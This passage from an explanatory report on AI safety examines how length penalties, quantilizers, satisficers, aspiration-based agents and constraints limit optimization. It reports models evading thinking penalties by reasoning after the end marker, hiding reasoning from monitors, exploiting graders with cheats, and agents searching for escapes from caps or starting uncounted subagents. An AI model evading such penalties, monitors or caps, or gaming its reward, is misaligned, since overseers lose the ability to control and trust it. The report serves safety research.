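The effort experiments and this one are compatible, because finding an exploit is different from using it. A model may need to think for a long time to discover a loophole, but very little to use one it already knows. A penalty on thinking could therefore make a model less likely to discover an exploit during a task, yet make training reinforce the exploit more strongly once some attempt has used it. The net effect on real models is unknown. The studies of length penalties described below measured accuracy, safety or the quality of the written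 reasoning, not how often models exploited flaws in the task reward.

### Effects on accuracy

Length penalties can shorten reasoning by more than half with little loss of accuracy, but some cause large drops in accuracy. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes experiments with a small Qwen model that solved 88.8% of a set of mathematics problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. The researchers rewarded short correct answers and penalized the length of wrong answers, but only a thirtieth as strongly. Accuracy held up at first but fell to 65.8% by the end of training, when responses averaged 901 tokens.

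The paper attributes the problem to how the training method, GRPO, compares answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty, and the division magnifies even a tiny difference. In a group of two wrong answers, the shorter one gets a value of +1 and the longer one −1, whatever the size of the penalty. Over many repetitions, this teaches the model to give up quickly on questions it can't answer.

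Applying the penalty only to correct answers was safer, but not reliably. One run ended with 84.4% accuracy at 2,255 tokens, while another with a different random start collapsed to 59.6%. A version that also weakened the penalty whenever accuracy dropped cut token use by 62% and kept accuracy close to its original level.

These failures complicate the self-protection argument, in which designers choose a penalty on thinking that is high enough to discourage long searches but low enough for the agent to do useful work. In GRPO, the penalty that training applies may be very different from the one designers specify. The penalty can also discourage useful thoughts. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty on every step gave the shortest answers but substantially lowered accuracy, especially on hard problems. Penalizing less important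 steps more heavily cut the average length from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens and gave the best accuracy of the penalties compared.

### Reasoning outside the count

AutoThink, described earlier, evaded a penalty on thinking by writing the marker that ends the reasoning and then continuing to reason. AdaptThink, a similar model, used the same length limit for all direct answers to prevent this, but the limit only partly worked. Gan and colleagues found that on AIME 2024 problems, the direct answers of three AdaptThink versions still averaged between about 4,100 and 6,500 tokens. A single limit is a poor test for hidden reasoning because the full reasoning for an easy question can be shorter than the plain write-up of a hard one.

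Gan and colleagues set a separate limit for each question and penalised any direct answer that exceeded it. Words typical of reasoning then appeared in fewer than 10% of direct answers. The model also used the direct mode less, answering directly on 1.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 22.8% for AutoThink after its first stage of training. The models differ in other ways too, but this pattern would make sense if the bonus for direct answers had encouraged AutoThink to use the direct mode mainly because it could still reason there. The evasion returned when the researchers removed the part of the reward that detected it.

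Other designers now guard in advance against a model continuing to reason after its thinking phase. In experiments on how much thinking helps a model to judge answers, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) limits the text after that phase to 100 tokens.

Reasoning could also move into the network's internal computation, which a token count does not measure. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in three small models. They shortened the models' reasoning with a hard limit on length, a target length in the prompt, or a bonus for being shorter than other answers to the same question. In one test, they added a misleading hint, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", to a medical question. A monitor then had to detect from the written reasoning alone whether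 the hint had changed the answer.

The monitor usually did about as well as before, because the models kept mentioning the hint even when they wrote much less. It did worse after very heavy compression. A second test measured whether the reasoning helped an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. The reasoning became less helpful in 11 of 15 cases, mainly because the models became less consistent. One model's consistency on a diabetes task fell from 99.4% to 83.5%. These results give little sign that the models were hiding their reasoning, though the hints were simple and the models had no reward for concealing them.

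When shortening a model's reasoning does remove information that a monitor needs, developers may be able to restore some of it with further training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that did this for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping its reasoning shorter. Developers often catch exploits by reading a model's reasoning, so a penalty that made exploits slightly rarer but much harder to detect could do more harm than good.

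Training for brevity can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with length. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of shortening a model's reasoning. After training to match a target length, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 58.8% of harmful requests, down from 68.8%, and completed more of the harmful tasks in a test of AI agents. When it was instead instructed to be concise, it responded safely to 63.0% of harmful requests and completed slightly fewer harmful agent tasks than it had without the instruction. The effect therefore depends on how developers shorten the reasoning as well as on how short it becomes.

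### Speed priors

A penalty on computation can also influence what kind of program training produces. Researchers call a bias towards programs that need less computation a *speed prior*. Some hope it would rule out deceptive models, since a deceptive model has to work out how to appear cooperative as well as how to do the task.

Much depends on whether the penalty applies to average or maximum computation. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* favours penalising the average. If the penalty applies to the maximum, a model that needs little computation for an easy input can use the rest, up to that maximum, for something else. A cap on reasoning tokens allows the same thing.

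A speed prior may also fail to constrain the methods a model finds through its own search. The fastest program for a wide variety of tasks may be one that searches for a method for each task. The quickest search may return methods that are simple to describe but slow to run, and some of these could be deceptive.

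## Is it safer to impose the limit than to give the agent a reason to hold back?

A penalty on thinking is part of the agent's own objective, so the agent scores higher if it evades the penalty. Designers could instead limit optimization from outside, for example by capping the number of plans the agent may consider.

An agent still has a reason to escape a limit imposed from outside its objective. In the stopping model, escaping a penalty of 0.02 points per plan gains the agent 0.2 points per decision. If designers replace the penalty with a cap of five plans, the best of five random plans scores 0.83 on average, compared with about 1 for an unlimited search, so escaping the cap gains almost as much, 0.17 points. The agent still maximises, so it will take an escape if one is among its five plans. But the cap does limit deliberate searching for an escape. An agent under the penalty can decide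 to accept the penalty for 1,000 plans, while a capped agent gets only five per decision until it escapes.

Other designs also change how the agent chooses among the plans it has found.

### Satisficing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested designing AI systems as satisficers, which accept any plan that scores above a threshold. Taylor and colleagues write that this would work well if a system always considered easy strategies before extreme ones. They use a paperclip example to show that the rule doesn't guarantee that order, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged.

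Once a satisficer has an acceptable plan, it gains nothing by finding a loophole. But its threshold excludes only low scores. If the coding assistant has to double a program's speed, a better algorithm and a table of stored answers both pass, and the assistant submits whichever it considers first. If the designers set the target too high for any legitimate program, only an exploit can meet it.

### Quantilizers

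Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to control which acceptable plan the agent takes. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as competent people doing the same job, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks it comes closer to maximising.

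Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and let h(a) ≥ 0 be the harm it does, which the designers don't know.

1. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by q.
2. It gives every other action a probability of zero, so no action has a probability above p(a)/q.
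3. Multiplying by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives an expected harm of at most (1/q) · Σ p(a)·h(a).

If q is 0.01 and the base distribution has an expected cost of 10⁻⁶, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10⁻⁴. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, because every action it might take is 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution.

A KL limit of 4.6 nats would protect much less than the quantilizer does. KL averages over outcomes, so a policy within that limit could raise the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to about 38%. The quantilizer can raise it only to one in 10,000. Under heavy-tailed errors, the policy that defeated the KL penalty made an extreme event 100,000 times as likely, and the quantilizer rules out policies like that.

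Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If a strategy gave any action a probability above p(a)/q, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the expected harm would then exceed the bound. The best strategy within this limit therefore gives the highest-scoring actions exactly p(a)/q.

A quantilizer's guarantee holds however long the agent thinks and whatever it knows, whereas the self-protection argument fails once the agent knows of a loophole. Even if a quantilizer recognises an escape and ranks it first, the probability that it chooses that escape is at most 1/q times the escape's probability under the base distribution.

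While the penalty on thinking works, however, the agent in the stopping model is a quantilizer. It draws plans at random and takes the first one above its threshold, which amounts to choosing at random from the top fraction q = √(2c) of plans. At c = 0.02, q is 0.2, so loopholes can become at most five times as likely, which matches the rise from 0.1% to 0.5% calculated earlier. When the agent learns that escapes exist, it raises its threshold and so lowers its own q, whereas an ordinary quantilizer's q stays where its designers set it.

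### Finding a safe base distribution

The bound protects only against actions that are rare in the base distribution. In the two-outcome example, the reference policy uses the timer exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit has the highest score. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would use it 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 would use it every time.

Delegation raises the same problem. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid handing its task to a maximiser, even when this would score highest, as long as such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. People rarely build a maximiser to finish a piece of work. But some current models start subagents in most of their runs, and a quantilizer based on one of those models would often do the same.

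Taylor and colleagues consider choosing the base distribution the main difficulty. A random action from it has to be safe, and one from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. Human behaviour may be safe enough, but it rarely contains solutions that people can't find themselves. Designers would also have to learn the distribution from examples. If the resulting imitator takes a harmful action 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take it half the time. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues would avoid this if someone could build it.

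A rough quantilizer is easy to build once you have a base distribution. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, suggests sampling answers from a language model, estimating the score that marks the top fraction, and then generating answers until one exceeds it. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and almost as good. It can return only one of its n samples, so it makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This bound limits how bad the result can be, but more optimization within the bound can still make it worse, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

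Sampling also takes more computation as q shrinks. Keeping the best of 100 answers is equivalent to halving the set of candidates about 6.6 times, and keeping the best of a million is equivalent to only about 20 halvings. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing probably can't compete with using larger models trained for longer. It also notes that imitating very capable agents means drawing from a riskier class of actions, including some by deceptive agents. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer directly would avoid the repeated sampling, but how to do this is an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

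### Long sequences of decisions

The bound applies to one choice. If an agent quantilizes n choices independently, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)ⁿ. With q = 0.01, three choices can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million combination by a factor of a million, so the bound allows that combination to become certain.

Quantilizing choices separately can make harm much more likely than quantilizing them together. In a simple game, an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the base distribution treats all numbers as equally likely. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each choice separately always picks two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs come up once in 64 draws from the base distribution, on average, so any harm that comes only from them becomes 64 times as likely. An agent that quantilizes the pair picks at random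 among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which makes the same harm at most eight times as likely.

If the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its parts, separate choices are safe, because the total rises by at most a factor of 1/q. But this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution makes both equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The agent could write a dangerous program this way without making any trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution.

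Quantilizing whole sequences avoids the problem, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. For a task with a known, finite set of states, designers can instead assume that the hidden harm belongs to the states the agent visits. The agent then maximises

E[R] − η · max over s of [Z(s)/Z₀(s)]

where R is the reward, Z(s) is how often the agent visits state s, Z₀(s) is how often the reference policy visits it, and η is the average hidden harm under the reference policy. The second term is the worst case, in which all of the harm lies in the state whose visits have risen most. An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows manageably with the size of the task.

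This version protects against the trading example only if the designers include the record in their description of the state. The reference policy then almost never visits a state whose record contains the dangerous program, so reaching one incurs an enormous penalty. If they leave the record out, every state the agent visits looks ordinary.

### When quantilizing is the best choice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than the alternatives. The agent's performance is its proxy reward U plus a hidden reward I that the designers forgot to specify. The designers also provide demonstrations, in which the hidden reward averages at least −k.

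If the hidden reward can be very bad but never good, a quantilizer has the best guarantee, which is the average U of its actions minus k/q. Suppose U averages 5 over all the demonstrations, 8 over the top 10% and 9 over the top 1%, and k is 0.1. Imitation guarantees 4.9, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 7, and one with q = 0.01 guarantees only −1.

If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. Large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can balance large hidden harms, and a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits. MIRI mentions the same weakness in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. If the hidden reward can be very high but cannot fall below a fixed amount, either imitation or full maximisation gives the best guarantee.

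Carey also shows that a penalty for unusual behaviour can fail where a quantilizer succeeds. An agent that includes such a penalty in its score and then picks the single best action takes that action with probability 1. If there are very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, so the chosen one becomes more likely by an almost unlimited factor. A quantilizer's protection therefore depends on choosing at random.

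Three experiments gave mixed results. Carey changed the rewards in simple simulated tasks so that they no longer matched true performance:

| Task | Proxy reward | What a reinforcement learner did | Quantilizers against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise about the same |
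| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learner in all three tasks. But they did worse than plain imitation in pinball, the only task where the theory guaranteed anything. One likely reason is that each quantilizer was a network trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so it only approximated the distribution the theory describes.

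### Setting the limit by the reliability of the score

The choice of q has so far been arbitrary. A proposal called *soft optimization* sets it according to how well the proxy tracks the true utility in ordinary situations. Designers can estimate this by comparing the two on examples kept out of training.

Suppose the proxy differs from the true utility by m on average under the base distribution. The difference is a kind of cost, so under a quantilizer it averages at most m/q. The true utility is therefore at least

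(average score of the quantilizer) − m/q

If the scores in the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals 1 − q/2 − m/q, which is highest when q = √(2m). The best q therefore rises with the average error m, which means the agent should optimize the score less when it is less reliable. With an average error of 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed utility is 0.9. With an error of 0.08, the best q is 0.4 and the guarantee falls to 0.6.

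An agent faces the same calculation if each plan it draws lowers its score by c. If it accepts a fraction q of plans, it draws 1/q plans on average, so its net score is its average score minus c/q. If designers set c equal to the average error m, the threshold that maximizes the agent's net score also gives them the best guarantee, which is a reason to choose that value. This result holds for any distribution of scores, but it requires the agent to draw plans from the base distribution and to expect no escapes.

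The full proposal keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across the utility functions that fit the data well enough. The result is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring plans because their scores are too uncertain.

The estimate of reliability can be very loose. One theoretical bound put the error of a handwritten-digit classifier at about 16%, when its estimated true error was 1.8%. In the evenly spread example, an error estimate nine times too high makes q three times too large, so the agent gives up much of its ability for no added safety. Competing developers would then be tempted to allow a little more optimization, and might not notice they had gone too far until it was too late. Setting q by a formula makes this temptation easier to resist than setting it by hand, but does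 not remove it.

A proof of optimality is also weaker support than it seems, because almost any regularizer, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Designers still have to judge which problem resembles their own. Soft optimization still favours plans whose scores are mistakenly high. It limits the damage from such a mistake but doesn't change what the agent would gain from it.

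### Agents that aim for a target

SatisfIA, a research project that includes Jobst Heitzig, drops maximisation altogether. In its simplest design, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target, called an *aspiration*. A satisficer accepts any amount above its threshold, but this agent misses its target if the expected total is too high.

Hitting a target on average isn't safe by itself. An agent told to restore the pre-industrial global temperature could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities chosen so that the average comes out right. SatisfIA's algorithm avoids this by steering towards moderate actions:

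1. It calculates the lowest and highest totals that the agent could expect from each state and each action.
2. It picks two candidate actions, one that can reach the target or falls short of it, and one that can reach the target or overshoots it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target.
4. When it sees the next state, it adjusts the target to the range that is now possible, and repeats the process.

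In the project's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market it buys one or two packs of three. If its goal is to get four apples on average, it can walk and buy a second pack a third of the time, or take public transport and always buy two packs. Walking is safer because it never leaves the agent with nothing. Because many plans meet the target, the designers can choose among them for safety. If the agent had to maximise apples, the only plan would be to walk and buy six.

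Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to instructions that involve several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. They prove that the agent's expected totals will fall within the permitted region if the region is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. When several actions would satisfy the instruction, they suggest preferring those that stay close to a default policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against maximising even these safety measures, and recommend choosing at random, with safer actions more likely to be chosen.

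An aspiration-based agent gains nothing from scoring above its target, which removes the usual reason to look for exploits, but it may still use one. Suppose the coding assistant aims for an average speed-up of 2. It could leave the program unchanged 99% of the time and submit a cheat that seems to run 101 times as fast the other 1%. The average is exactly 2, so only the additional safety criteria can rule this out.

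The method is also far from current practice. SatisfIA assumes that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from what the agent learns, which excludes systems made of one large neural network. The proofs cover finite tasks in which the agent never returns to an earlier state.

### Constraints instead of fixed penalties

Developers who train neural networks can set a limit in a more familiar way, by replacing a fixed penalty with a constraint. They then specify the permitted level of a quantity rather than how heavily to penalize it.

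This difference matters when designers don't know how much an exploit scores. In the two-outcome example, if the exploit scores one point more than honest work, a KL penalty with β = 0.5 keeps it to 6.9% of responses. If it scores three points more, the same penalty allows 80%. A constraint of 0.1 nats keeps it to about 8% however much it scores.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give three reasons to prefer constraints for requirements that are not negotiable. The first is that there may be no fixed penalty that leads to the right solution. Suppose a developer wants to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The solution is x ≈ 0.52. With a penalty, the developer minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is more than 1, it is at x = 0, which stays far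 below the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. If c is 1, both ends are minima, so no value of c gives 0.52. This can't happen if the objective and constraints are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but in neural network training they rarely are.

The second reason is that the right penalty takes effort to find. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights matched that level, and the closest one that met the requirement had 74% accuracy. A constrained method matched it with 15 of 20 settings, at 84% accuracy. In another test, developers needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that removed half of a network's parameters.

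Their third reason is that a stated limit makes developers easier to hold accountable. Raising the limit visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight may look like just a training adjustment.

The constrained method in these tests still uses a penalty, but adjusts its weight during training. The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls when the model is well within it. A constraint offers some protection against a flawed measure because the agent gains nothing by reducing the measure below the limit. The maximiser in the pink-car example would therefore have no reason to lock out the staff once its measured impact was within the limit.

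However, a constraint does not make the measure more accurate. If a developer limits the measured amount of thinking, a model can satisfy the limit by thinking in ways that aren't measured, and this raises its score whenever the limit was holding it back. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that a model may break a constraint in use even if it satisfied that constraint on its training data, and that training can oscillate as the weight adjusts.

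### Using a penalty and a limit together

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are often better for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Unlike editing the grader, which is always wrong, how much an agent thinks is usually such a quantity, because nobody can name a number of tokens at which thinking becomes dangerous.

A penalty also lets the agent adjust its search to each task. In the stopping model, an agent that loses 0.02 points for each plan it considers will consider five on average. It is as likely to take a loophole as an agent that always considers five, but its honest plans average 0.9 instead of 0.83, because it stops at once when its first plan is good and continues when its early plans are poor.

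The weakness of giving the agent a reason to hold back is that nothing limits how long it can search in a single decision. Designers could add an enforced cap of 20 plans per decision. An agent that expects no escapes would reach this cap in only about 1% of decisions, so it would lose little usefulness. If one plan in a thousand were an escape, an agent hunting for one would have to spread its search over about 50 decisions instead of finishing in a single decision. It would also reach the cap nearly every time, which the designers could notice.

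The cap would do much less against an agent that already knows roughly where to look, since 20 well-chosen plans may be enough to find a loophole. The cap also has to cover any subagents the agent starts. A developer can enforce this on its own servers by counting all the computation a task uses there, but not on machines it doesn't control.
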